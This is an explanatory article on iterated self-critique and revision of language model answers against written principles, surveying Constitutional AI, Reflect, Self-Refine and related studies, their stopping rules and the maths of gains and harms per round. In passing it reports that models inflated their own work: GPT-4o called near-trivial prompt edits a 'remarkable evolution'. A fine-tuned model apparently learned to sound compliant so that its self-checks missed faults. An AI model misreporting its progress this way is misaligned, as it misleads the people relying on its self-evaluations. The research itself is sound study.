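# Iterated self-critique against written principles: when to stop, and how it compares with external checkers

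## How does a model critique and revise its own answer against written principles?

A language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The text that a person or program gives the model is the prompt, and the model's response is its answer. Developers first pre-train the model on general text, which gives it broad knowledge. They then fine-tune it on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, so that it learns to answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likens fine-tuning to teaching a student through practice and feedback.

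A developer can put a model's answer back into a prompt with a list of written principles, ask the model where the answer falls short of them, and ask for a better version. The principles say in ordinary language what an answer should or should not do, such as "avoid stereotypes" or "keep answers short", and many researchers call the list a constitution. A critique is text in which a model points out where an answer breaks a principle, and a revision is an answer that the model rewrites in response to a critique. One critique followed by one revision makes a round.

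In self-critique, the model that wrote an answer critiques it without new outside information. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) calls this intrinsic self-correction and excludes search results, tool output and any hint about the right answer. The principles do not count as outside information because they are the same for every answer and give no evidence about whether a particular answer meets them. Critique by a second copy of the model, reading the answer in a fresh prompt, is also self-critique. Anything else that judges the answer, whether another model, a trained classifier (a model that only sorts texts into categories), a program or a person, is an external checker.

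### The procedure in Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, made the loop of critique and revision against written principles widely known. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. They began with a model that had been fine-tuned only to be helpful, so it would comply with almost any request.

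The method's supervised phase starts from a prompt that a person or another model has written to draw out harmful content. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. A program then adds a fixed instruction to the conversation, telling the model to identify ways in which its last answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes a critique, noting that entering someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. Another fixed instruction tells the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the model produces a revision that advises against the intrusion. Finally, the program drops the critique and places the revision directly after the original prompt. The result is again a prompt followed by an answer, so the sequence can be repeated.

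Bai and colleagues call each pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision, a principle. They wrote 16, all about harmlessness and many of them similar in meaning. The program drew one at random for every round, so no single round compared an answer with the whole list. One principle tells the model to look for anything unsuitable for young children. Another tells it to consider whether the answer sounds like something a sensitive friend or therapist would say. Several tell it to make the strongest argument that the answer was harmful, whether or not it was. Anthropic's public explanation, *Claude's Constitution* (2023), confirms that the model uses one principle at a time but sees each of them many times during training.

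The model sometimes lost track of its role and wrote a critique where a revision belonged, so Bai and colleagues added worked examples of both to the prompt. They also tried asking for a revision without a critique. The critique helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The researchers kept the critique step, partly because it may give some view of the model's reasoning, even though many critiques were inaccurate or overstated.

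Constitutional AI ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, producing about 731,000 revisions. People had written 42,496 of the prompts and a model the rest. It then fine-tuned a model on the revisions from all four rounds, starting from one that had only been pre-trained rather than the one that had written the critiques. The training data also included ordinary answers to about 135,000 other requests to keep the model helpful. Because the data left out the critiques, the new model learned to answer in the revised style directly but was not trained to write critiques. Constitutional AI also has a reinforcement-learning phase (training by reward), in which a model compares two answers under a principle and picks the less harmful one instead of writing critiques.

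### Two rounds on one answer

Suppose a child types "My goldfish died. Why?" into a homework app. The table shows an imaginary answer going through two rounds of critique and revision, under principles that paraphrase two of Bai and colleagues' sixteen.

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| First answer | Goldfish usually die of ammonia poisoning. Waste builds up in the bowl, burns the gills, and the fish suffocates. You should have changed the water more often. |
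| Principle, round 1 | An answer should be suitable for young children. |
| Critique, round 1 | Burned gills and suffocation may frighten a young child, and the answer does not explain what ammonia is. |
| Revision, round 1 | Fish need clean water to breathe. In a small bowl the water gets dirty quickly, and that can make a fish ill. You should have changed the water more often. |
| Principle, round 2 | An answer should be thoughtful and kind, like one from a caring friend. |
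| Critique, round 2 | The last sentence blames the child, and the answer shows no sympathy for the loss of a pet. |
| Revision, round 2 | I'm sorry about your goldfish. Fish need clean water to breathe, and in a small bowl it gets dirty quickly, which can make a fish ill. Many people don't know this with their first fish. A bigger tank with a filter helps a lot. |

The reproach to the child remained after the first round because that round's critique applied a different principle. The procedure also has no step that checks the second revision against the first principle. Here the second revision happens to satisfy both, but making the answer kinder could just as well have brought back a frightening detail.

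The procedure also has no way to stop when an answer needs no further work. Bai and colleagues print a four-round example that begins with a question about shoplifting. The first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks. The second critique describes this answer as "perfect", but the model still produces a second revision, which is almost identical. The third revision adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the fourth revision drops every mention of the law. The first revision would arguably have been more useful to an adult asking the question.

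### Training data and live correction

Constitutional AI runs the loop in the laboratory to produce training examples, and users interact only with the final model. Other papers also use the loop to produce training examples but change the principles or the wording. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) has the model return its critique as a short rationale with a list of required changes, restricts the revision to those changes, and fine-tunes a small open model, Mistral, on the results. *Statutory AI* (2026) uses articles of a penal code as its principles, selected by hand for each category of harmful request. The model therefore has no articles to critique its answer against when a request has no category.

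Anthropic still trains its model Claude on a constitution, but in January 2026 it replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Claude now uses that document to write example conversations, suitable answers and rankings of answers for training later versions. The document is 84 pages long, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), and a text of that length is hard to divide neatly into one-line instructions for a critique.

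The loop can also run while a user waits, so that the model corrects an answer before anyone reads it. *Self-Refine* (2023) did this without any training, using separate prompts for the first answer, the feedback and the improved version. It had no constitution and instead judged answers on qualities suited to the task, such as how engaging a dialogue reply was. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added written principles to the live loop. The model receives the entire constitution before it answers, then scores its own answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any score falls below 3, it writes a critique and a revision. Otherwise the first answer goes out unchanged. Unlike in Constitutional AI, the model considers all the principles together and can leave a good answer alone.

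Bell and colleagues tested this with a constitution of twelve principles chosen to be unfamiliar and difficult. A stronger language model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers. The violation rate fell from 7.7 to 3.5 percent with GPT-4.1-mini as the answering model, and from 47.3 to 13.3 percent with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each rate is the share of answer-principle pairs in which the answer violated the principle. With twelve principles, a rate of 3.5 percent could mean that anywhere from about 3.5 to about 41 percent of answers broke at least one principle, depending on whether the violations cluster in a few answers or spread over many.

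A developer who collects training data can inspect and filter the revisions, which need to be better than the first answers only on average. In live use, a revision that makes an answer worse goes directly to a person, and the loop uses extra computation every time. On the difficult constitution, Bell and colleagues' procedure took five times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) as a single answer. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 revised answers from their live loop, its average score without any principles in the prompt rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, close to the loop's 4.65. Yet running the loop on a fine-tuned model could give worse results than running it on the original. Bell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had taught the model to sound as if it followed the principles, so its self-evaluation missed faulty answers. Most of the same group later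 tried to combine the two uses in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where they trained models to write a draft, a critique and a revision in one pass when given principles they had not seen in training.

### Measuring the critic and the round

Whether a round of self-critique improves an answer depends on how often the critic is right and how the revision changes the answer. Both are easy to measure on math problems with known answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad problems and then reviewed its own solutions without seeing the correct answers. It revised each rejected solution once.

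| First answer | Number | Flagged by the critic | Outcome after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 48 | 41 | 9 became right |
| Right | 52 | 18 | 3 became wrong |

Recall is the share of faulty answers that the critic flags, here 41 of 48, or 85 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of sound answers that the critic wrongly flags, 18 of 52, or 35 percent. The recovery rate is the share of faulty answers that the round repairs, 9 of 48, or 19 percent. The harm rate is the share of sound answers that the round spoils, 3 of 52, or 6 percent. Tanveer's repair rate of 15 percent is instead a share of the 59 answers that the critic rejected. With written principles the definitions stay the same, with "breaks a principle" in place of "wrong", but someone has to judge which answers break one, and that judgement may be mistaken.

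Recall alone means little, since a critic that rejects every answer reaches 100 percent. The critic's verdicts also don't determine what happens to the answers. For this reason, *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) keeps verdicts strictly separate from revisions, and uses "correction" for recovery and "corruption" for harm. In Tanveer's experiment, 15 of the 18 false alarms did no damage because the model repeated its correct answer. Of the 41 wrong answers that the critic caught, 23 became different wrong answers and 9 did not change.

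The recovery and harm rates together fix the net effect of a round. If *a* is the share of first answers that are sound, then, as Zhang sets out,

change in the share of sound answers = (1 − *a*) × recovery rate − *a* × harm rate.

For Tanveer's counts this gives 0.48 × 9/48 − 0.52 × 3/52 = 0.09 − 0.03, a gain of six percentage points, which is too small to be statistically significant with 100 problems. By the same formula, a loop that helps a weak model can hurt a strong one. Reitich calculates that when 95 percent of first answers are sound, even a perfect recovery rate can't make up for a harm rate above one in nineteen, or 5.3 percent. The harm rate in Tanveer's experiment was 5.8 percent, although it rests on only three spoiled answers. For many everyday requests, the share of sound first answers is much higher than 95 percent. On a short constitution of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness,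 Bell and colleagues measured a violation rate of 0.27 percent before any critique, so revision could fix very few answers but could spoil many.

A developer using a critique-and-revision loop has to choose a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of rounds or a passing score, because each further round can repair a faulty answer or ruin a sound one. The developer also has to decide whether to trust the critic, since the same model wrote the answer. If it misunderstood a principle while writing, it may well misunderstand it in the same way while checking.

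## What makes the loop of critique and revision stop?

A model can usually find something to criticise when prompted to, so a loop of critique and revision needs a stopping condition. The program that sends the prompts applies this condition, which may be a limit on rounds or cost. It may instead depend on the scores the model gives its own answers, how much successive drafts differ, the model's statement that it has finished, or information from outside the model. Conditions of this second kind may never be met, so developers often add a cap on the number of rounds.

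### A fixed number of rounds

The simplest program gets an answer, repeats critique and revision *n* times and returns the last draft. Constitutional AI used four rounds. The amount of computation is predictable, but the loop keeps revising an answer that is already good, as the shoplifting example in Constitutional AI showed.

*GIER* (Dewri, 2025) also used a fixed number of rounds, running five on every example, with four models and 100 examples for each of three tasks. Its written criteria describe faults, which Dewri calls gaps, rather than rules to follow. For questions about privacy policies, one gap is that the selected sentences stray into themes well beyond the question. In each round the model scores its latest answer from 0 to 10 on every gap, explains the scores, plans its changes and revises the answer if necessary. The next prompt contains all the earlier scores, explanations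 and drafts. In principle the loop could instead end when the scores stop rising.

Most of the quality measures settled by the third round, so the last two rounds added little, and they probably used the most compute because the prompt grows every round. In the privacy task, the loop also made some results worse. GPT-4.1 had to decide whether a policy answered a question and, if so, pick out the relevant sentences. Between its first answer and the fifth revision, the share of relevant sentences it found rose from 45 to 66 percent, but the share of its selected sentences that were relevant fell from 68 to 53 percent. It also wrongly treated 33 of the 50 unanswerable questions as answerable at the end, up from 21 at the start. A fixed number of rounds doesn't account for whether a developer cares more about completeness, which would favor continuing, or precision, which would favor stopping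 early.

Dewri names reliable stopping criteria as an open research direction, and also warns that a model may write text that appears to close a gap but is factually wrong. The model's own scores are an obvious candidate for a stopping criterion, but they would end the loop too soon if they were based on that appearance.

### A cap on cost

A budget cap works like a fixed number of rounds, except that the program adds up the tokens, time or money used after each round and stops when the total passes a limit. The cap matters because a loop can use many tokens on answers that need little work. Bell and colleagues adapted Self-Refine's loop to written principles and compared its token use with that of a single answer. On their difficult constitution of twelve principles, a single answer took 742 tokens on average, one cycle of the adapted loop took 7,277, and the full loop took 20,744. On a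 short constitution that the model already followed almost perfectly, the full loop took 9,267 tokens, 58 times the 159 needed for a single answer.

A cap on the number of rounds ends the loop regardless of how good the answer is. The program then returns the latest draft, which may be worse than an earlier one. It could save every draft and choose among them, but something would again have to judge which draft is best.

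### A threshold on the model's own scores

Reflect, the live procedure by Bell and colleagues, uses such a threshold. Its full algorithm runs as follows.

1. The model writes a first answer with the whole constitution in its prompt.
2. A second prompt shows the model the constitution, the request and the answer. The model rates from 1 to 5 how far it agrees that the answer conforms to each principle, where 1 means "strongly disagree", 3 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree".
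3. If the lowest score, min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) for *n* principles, is 3 or higher, the answer goes to the user and the procedure ends.
4. Otherwise a third prompt names the principles that scored badly. The model reasons about them, writes a critique and then writes a revision, all in one response. The critique comes before the revision so that the model can draw on it while rewriting.
5. The program either returns the revision or goes back to step 2 with the revision in place of the first answer. It can repeat this until no principle scores below 3 or until it reaches a set number of rounds.

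Users can choose a threshold other than 3. Bell and colleagues ran one round in all their experiments because they found this was often enough for constitutions of five to twelve principles. Their lower violation rates therefore come from a loop that used the threshold only to decide whether to start a revision, not to judge whether the revision was good enough.

In one of their examples, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect a family, and the constitution has four principles. The model scored its first answer 2 for considering all perspectives, 4 for keeping to the limits of its role, 3 for asking clarifying questions and 4 for conciseness. The 2 triggered a revision, which added a passage on how communities differ in their views of gun ownership. The new answer is about 115 words long, up from fewer than 70, and still asks no clarifying question. A second pass through step 2 might have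 lowered the conciseness score, but the procedure ended after one revision.

Using the lowest score rather than the average makes the test strict, because one low score can keep the loop going. In another example, a user asked GPT-4.1-mini for ways to cause psychological harm through online trolling, and the model declined. It gave its answer an average of 4.0 across twelve principles, but only a 1 for gentle humour and a 2 for stating its confidence. The revision then compared a troll to a dinner guest who insists on juggling knives. The principle asks for humour only "where culturally appropriate", and humour may not be appropriate in an answer about harassment.

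The test also becomes stricter as the list of principles grows. Suppose a model wrongly gives a satisfied principle a low score 5 percent of the time, and these errors are independent. A sound answer would then fail at least one of four principles in 19 percent of cases, and at least one of twelve in 46 percent. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but Bell and colleagues found that the model's self-evaluation tended to report violations that their stronger judge did not. If a program repeats the loop until every score passes, these false alarms can keep sending a sound answer through revision until it reaches the cap on rounds.

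Scores can also be too generous. In a conversation about persuading a child to do chores, the small model Mistral gave its answer a 3 on three principles, even though it noted beside each score that the answer did not meet the principle. The answer had failed to present several cultural views, favour local resources or ask clarifying questions. Only scores below 3 triggered revision, so all three principles passed, and the revision dealt only with a missing reference to American history. Raising the threshold to 4 would have caught these cases but also sent many more sound answers into revision.

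The meaning of a score depends on the prompt. The prompts for the adapted Self-Refine loop used a scale with a maximum of 36 points and included the statement that most good answers score between 24 and 32. With those prompts, a program that stopped only at full marks would seldom stop before its cap on rounds.

### No further change between drafts

A program can also compare each draft with the one before and stop when the two are similar enough. For short answers, it can look for an exact match. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had models check factual answers with a search engine and ended the loop early if an answer stayed the same over two consecutive corrections. Longer texts rarely match word for word, so the program needs a measure of similarity.

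In *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), Freeman, Kicklighter and other engineers at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, tested a rule that stops when successive plans are similar enough. They asked GPT-5 up to five times, with no critique in between, for a three-stage plan to build a system that collects sensor data. After each new plan, GPT-5 rated its similarity to the previous one from 0 to 1. The program stopped once the rating reached 0.85 and returned the latest plan, which GPT-5 then compared with the first. Over 100 trials, it preferred the later plan 75 times, saw no difference 18 times and preferred the first plan 7 times.

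Freeman and colleagues suspected that the similarity test was a poor guide to quality, since two very similar plans can leave out the same requirement. Both plans come from the same model and prompt, so whatever led the model to overlook a requirement once is likely to do so again. If the request asks for acceptance criteria for every task and neither plan has any, the two plans agree on that point. Repetition can expose errors that vary from one draft to the next, but an error that recurs every time makes the plans look stable. In a critique-and-revision loop the drafts are even less independent, because each one is an edit of the last.

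The test also failed in the opposite direction. In some trials the score reached 0.85 even though one plan included a task the other lacked, such as setting up automated testing and release. GPT-5's scores seem to have depended more on how similarly the plans were structured than on whether they covered the same requirements.

### A quota of flaws

Freeman and colleagues then dropped the similarity test. They prompted GPT-5 to write one plan, prompted it again to identify exactly three inaccuracies, vague statements or missed requirements, and used a third prompt to have it correct all of them. The loop ended after that single round. They fixed the number at three so that the model could not return an empty critique and anyone could check that the critique had taken place. GPT-5 chose the revised plan over the first one in all 10 trials.

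Ten trials can't establish an improvement on 75 percent, though this looks like a clear one. If the true rate were still 75 percent, ten successes out of ten would happen about one time in 18. All ten trials used the same request. The same model wrote and judged both plans, and the judging prompt labelled them "control" and "method", so the model could tell which plan was supposed to be better.

A quota of three faults helps if a model tends to approve its own work too readily. If the answer is sound, however, the model must report three faults that do not exist, and the next prompt tells it to correct them. The critic's false-positive rate is then 100 percent, and the harm rate depends on how much the model changes to repair imaginary faults. If the answer has six faults, three go unmentioned. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that a model with nothing external to check against may fill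 its quota with points of style, and that counting the judge's verdicts can't show whether it did. Because the critic can never report that an answer is good enough, the program also needs a fixed number of rounds to end the loop.

### The model's own verdict that it has finished

A program can ask the model whether the answer needs more work, instead of asking for scores, and stop when the model says no. In the adapted Self-Refine loop, the critique had to end with a line saying "yes" or "no" to further revision. A "no" is useful only if the model has applied the right standard. With Self-Refine's original prompts, Bell and colleagues found that the model sometimes judged answers by standards it had probably absorbed in training, such as general helpfulness, instead of by the constitution it was given. They had to rewrite the prompts to hold it to the written principles. Developers can also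 train a model to decide whether to revise a draft, but this loop relies on prompting alone.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, studied how models decide when to stop revising without an outside signal. They revised a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation to shape a model's behaviour. Each run began with an empty system prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted the draft, discarded it or used a tool to declare that no further improvement was worthwhile. If it adopted the draft, the next cycle started from that version. The program ended any run that reached 20 versions.

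Each of six models ran three times under each of three instructions, for 54 runs in total. One instruction set no goal, one asked the model to make itself happier, and one asked it to create a better version of itself. All three made clear that stopping was acceptable.

| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished (of 9) | Average number of versions adopted | Share of drafts it discarded |
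|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3.0 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 12.6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 13.7 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 17.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 18.0 | 4% |

Both Claude models stopped in every run, and GPT-4o stopped in 11 percent. To test whether the limit of 20 versions had cut GPT-4o short, Stroganov let one run continue to 101 versions, and the model still did not stop. The average in the table counts that run as 20. The instruction also affected stopping. Models declared themselves finished in 15 of 18 runs with no goal, but in only 7 of 18 when the task was to become better. Grok-4 stopped in all six runs under the other two instructions but in none of the three that asked for improvement. Those three ended when the conversation grew too long for the system to process. A critique prompt that asks for improvements may likewise discourage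 a model from reporting that there are none left to make.

GPT-4o's changes in the long run hardly amounted to improvement. Its prompt stayed at about 200 to 300 words, and roughly 30 percent of the distinct words changed with each version. Version 50 kept the eight sections of version 49 and replaced labels such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". GPT-4o's note on it described a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 made much smaller changes and described them in similar terms. It once added "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward".

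A stopping rule based on similarity would have treated Grok-4 and GPT-4o very differently. Stroganov measured the overlap between consecutive versions as the number of words that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. Under the instruction to improve, Grok-4's overlap rose above 0.9 by the fourth or fifth version, so a threshold of 0.85 would have ended its runs early. GPT-4o's overlap was typically around 0.5, so the same threshold would almost never have stopped it. In one of the runs with the instruction to become happier, Gemini-3 Pro described itself as a weaver, then decided that a tapestry is dead and became a gardener, and later returned to images it had already rejected. A program that compares only neighbouring drafts would not detect such a cycle.

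Stroganov also audited whether the later versions were better, using the runs that asked for improvement. For a sample of the changes each model had adopted, the model gave new answers to a question from its own tests, one under the old system prompt and one under the new. It then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The audit covered five models because Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available. The table leaves out each run's first version, whose only competitor was an empty prompt.

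| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | No consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Grok-4 | 19 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4o could not reliably tell the answers apart in any of its 19 comparisons, but it kept adopting new versions. GPT-5.1 preferred the older version twice as often as the newer one, often because the newer prompt led to longer and less concrete answers. So if a model doesn't say it is finished, that is weak evidence that useful work remains.

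The audit also gives little evidence on whether a model was right to stop. The two Claude models adopted so few versions that the audit had only six comparisons for them beyond the first versions, and these split evenly. Claude Opus 4.5 won 7 of 10 comparisons when the first versions are included, but five of those wins were against an empty prompt. Claude said it stopped because its tests had turned up no fault, and nobody checked whether an outsider would have found one. None of the models considered in its notes that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance. The audit also used the same models as judges, so it measured whether a model could see a difference in its own answers, not whether the answers had objectively improved.

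There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to critique against a constitution. The models were rewriting general instructions for themselves without a list of principles, so they had to decide what "better" meant. An answer to one question is a narrower target, and a model may find it easier to recognise when it has met a written requirement. There were also only three runs for each combination. Still, the findings suggest that whether a model declares its work finished depends heavily on the model and on how the prompt describes the task, so a developer can't assume that a stopping rule based on this verdict will still work after the model is replaced.

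### A signal from outside the model

The remaining option is to let something other than the model's opinion end the loop. In CRITIC, the model writes an answer, then checks it with a tool, such as a search engine for facts or a code interpreter for calculations. It writes a critique based on what the tool returns. If the answer is correct according to the critique, the program returns it. Otherwise the model revises it and repeats the cycle, up to three times for factual questions.

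External feedback is limited by the quality of the tool and by how well the model interprets the output. For factual questions, the search tool returned at most 400 characters from the top-ranked web page, and the model had to decide whether they supported its answer. Running a program in a code interpreter shows whether it runs and what number it produces, but not whether it represents the problem correctly. For a principle such as "be thoughtful and kind", there may be no suitable tool.

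Gou and colleagues' 2023 experiments used models that are now old, but their design separates the decision to stop from the revision itself, which other studies mix together. On one set of factual questions, ChatGPT's score for matching the reference answers rose from 64.3 to 74.9 with a search tool, but only to 67.3 when the model had to write the evidence itself. That comparison can't show how much the stopping signal contributed, because the tool also supplied facts for the revision. In another version of the experiment, the program used the known correct answers to decide which answers to revise. Developers don't have those answers in live use, but this version shows how much a perfect decision to stop would help. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered 84.0 percent correctly before revision. When feedback from a code interpreter guided the decision,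 revision reduced accuracy to 80.7 percent. When the program revised only the wrong answers, accuracy rose to 91.0 percent.

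## When does another round improve the answer, and when does it make it worse?

The value of another round depends on how many faults the earlier rounds left to repair. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions sometimes improved the answer further, but this was hard to see by reading. They also scored the revisions with a preference model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how much people would like a new one. Its harmlessness scores rose with every revision, which suggested that more rounds help. However, the researchers advised caution because such scores are less calibrated at the high end, where a further rise is a poor guide to what people would prefer.

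### Violations and cost in Reflect's experiments

Bell and colleagues counted violations instead of relying on a preference score. Reflect's single round more than halved GPT-4.1-mini's violation rate on the twelve difficult principles. It did even better on another constitution of ten principles, such as mentioning major events in US history and never refusing a question outright, where the rate fell from 10.4 to 2.0 percent of answer-principle pairs. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral also improved on both constitutions. Even the smallest improvement, Mistral's drop from 4.0 to 2.9 percent, was too large to attribute to chance.

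These results can't show what a second round would have done. The closest evidence is from the adapted Self-Refine loop, which the researchers ran both for one cycle and in full, again with GPT-4.1-mini.

| Constitution | Procedure | Tokens per answer | Multiple of a single answer | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve difficult principles | Single answer | 742 | 1.0 | 7.7% |
| | Reflect, one round | 3,717 | 5.0 | 3.5% |
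| | Adapted Self-Refine, one cycle | 7,277 | 9.8 | 1.8% |
| | Adapted Self-Refine, full run | 20,744 | 28.0 | 1.4% |
| Honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness | Single answer | 159 | 1.0 | 0.27% |
| | Reflect, one round | 591 | 3.7 | 0.20% |
| | Adapted Self-Refine, one cycle | 4,502 | 28.2 | 0.60% |
| | Adapted Self-Refine, full run | 9,267 | 58.2 | 0.53% |

On the difficult constitution, the first Self-Refine cycle used about 9,300 extra tokens for every violation it removed. If the later cycles caused the difference between the two runs, they used about 256,000 tokens per violation removed. A developer might still run them where a single violation would be very serious, but for most purposes the first cycle provided nearly all the benefit.

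On the short constitution, the violation rate roughly doubled after Self-Refine, but the counts are very small. If the test used 500 prompts, as in the main experiments, it covered 1,500 answer-principle pairs, and the four percentages correspond exactly to 4, 3, 9 and 8 violations. If 13 violations fell at random between two equally good procedures, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would happen about 27 percent of the time. The judge could also be wrong about a few pairs, since on the harder constitutions GPT-4.1 agreed with human raters on only 81 to 89 percent of judgements about whether an answer broke a principle. So the table doesn't establish that Self-Refine made the answers worse, and Reflect's drop from four violations to three isn't evidence of improvement.

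Revision may still do real damage. The first answers broke the difficult constitution's principles 29 times as often as the short one's, but the adapted loop revised only 60 percent more answers under the difficult constitution. Most of its revisions under the short constitution were therefore probably to answers that had nothing wrong with them.

Factual accuracy seems to have held up better after a round of revision. With the twelve difficult principles in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini solved 95.00 percent of 1,319 school mathematics problems before Reflect's revision and 95.07 percent after it, a difference of one problem. On 500 general-knowledge questions, it scored 85.8 percent both before and after.

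### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

The formula given earlier for the effect of one round can be extended to many. Let *v* be the violation rate before a round, this time as the share of answers that are faulty, *r* the recovery rate and *h* the harm rate. The round leaves a share 1 − *r* of the faulty answers unrepaired and spoils a share *h* of the sound ones, so the next violation rate is

*v*′ = *v*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *v*)*h*.

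The rate stops changing when a round repairs exactly as many answers as it spoils, that is, when *vr* = (1 − *v*)*h*. Solving for *v* gives the break-even level:

*b* = *h* / (*r* + *h*).

If the violation rate is above *b*, a round lowers it. If it is below *b*, a round raises it. Subtracting *b* from both sides of the first formula gives

*v*′ − *b* = (1 − *r* − *h*)(*v* − *b*),

so each round multiplies the distance from the break-even level by 1 − *r* − *h*. As long as *r* and *h* add up to less than 1, the violation rate moves towards *b* without ever crossing it.

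Suppose a round repairs half of the faulty answers and spoils 1 percent of the sound ones. The round breaks even when about 2 percent (0.01/0.51) of the answers are faulty beforehand.

| Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

Out of 1,000 answers in the upper row, the first round repairs 40 and spoils about 9. In the lower row, it repairs 5 and spoils about 10. The critic and the reviser are equally good in both rows, and only the quality of the first answers differs. At the limit, each further round still repairs about ten in every 1,000 answers and spoils about ten others, so a steady average doesn't mean that individual answers have settled.

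By the same arithmetic, a revision round can make a good model's answers worse overall by spoiling only a small share of them. Self-Refine's first cycle on the short constitution raised the violation rate from 0.27 to 0.60 percent. To do that, it had to spoil only 0.33 percent of the sound answer-principle pairs if it repaired no violations, or 0.60 percent if it repaired them all.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same rule in terms of accuracy and tested it over five rounds with eight models and eight sets of tasks. They used the recovery and harm rates from a single round to predict the whole accuracy curve, and the predictions came close to the observed values. When they set the starting accuracy of one model, Llama 3 8B, at values from 0 to 100 percent, it reached the same final accuracy each time, so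 repeated revision made a set of entirely correct answers worse. When they stopped revising each answer as soon as it was correct, which reduces the harm rate to zero, accuracy climbed towards 100 percent, as the formula predicts.

### Why the rates change from round to round

The formula treats recovery and harm as constant. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant for Llama 3 8B, but their setup favoured this result. Each round only repeated the question and showed the model its latest answer, without a history of drafts and critiques.

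The recovery rate is likely to fall in later rounds, partly because some faults are easier to repair than others. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and that each round repairs 90 percent of the easier half and 10 percent of the harder half. The first round repairs 36 and 4, for a recovery rate of 50 percent. Of the 40 faults that remain, 36 are the harder kind, so the second round repairs only about 7 of them, or 18 percent. With a harm rate of 1 percent, the first round also spoils 9 sound answers. If these are as hard to repair as the other remaining faults, the second round repairs about nine answers and spoils nearly ten, leaving the violation rate at about 5 percent. If the recovery rate had stayed at 50 percent, the second round would have lowered the violation rate from 4.9 to 3.4 percent.

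Experiments with several rounds mostly fit this picture of falling returns. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (July 2026), models that revised their own answers up to five times on the MalAlgoQA question set gained almost nothing after the first pass. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes a method that learns where to redirect a model's reasoning, and tests up to three corrections with two small Qwen models. The first correction brought most of the gain. When every new answer replaced the old one, the smaller model improved through all three rounds, while the larger one peaked at the second and declined slightly at the third. Constant rates can't produce such a peak, because accuracy that rises at first would keep rising toward its limit. The decline was small, though, and could partly be noise.

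Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by removing the critic's mistakes. They gave 19 models written requirements that a program can check, such as an exact word count, words that must appear in certain positions, or forbidden words. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. The loop stopped at the first draft that met all the requirements, so later revisions couldn't spoil a correct answer. If each revision had the same chance, above zero, of fixing a failed draft, success should have kept climbing towards 100 percent. On the word-placement tasks, many models instead levelled off after the early rounds. Average final success across the 19 models was 47 percent on these tasks and 42 percent on exact length, where several models kept improving almost to the last round.

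Another round may not fix the violations even when the critic finds all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 met the requirements at least 98 percent of the time in every kind of task, so the strongest current models can make good use of exact feedback, but many weaker models could not. When the feedback called for changes ranging from cutting 10 words to adding 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B's typical revision left the word count unchanged. Failed loops also often repeated an earlier draft exactly, and a loop that had done so was much less likely to succeed afterwards.

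Earlier drafts can also make a model's later answers worse. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B became steadily less accurate over repeated refinement, whereas a majority vote among its independent answers became steadily more accurate. The paper attributes the decline to errors in the prompt, which lead the model to make similar ones. GPT-OSS-20B was among the models most prone to this effect, so its decline may not be typical. Jiang and colleagues tried removing the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft and its feedback. Models differed in how often they then stopped repeating drafts, but final success did not reliably improve.

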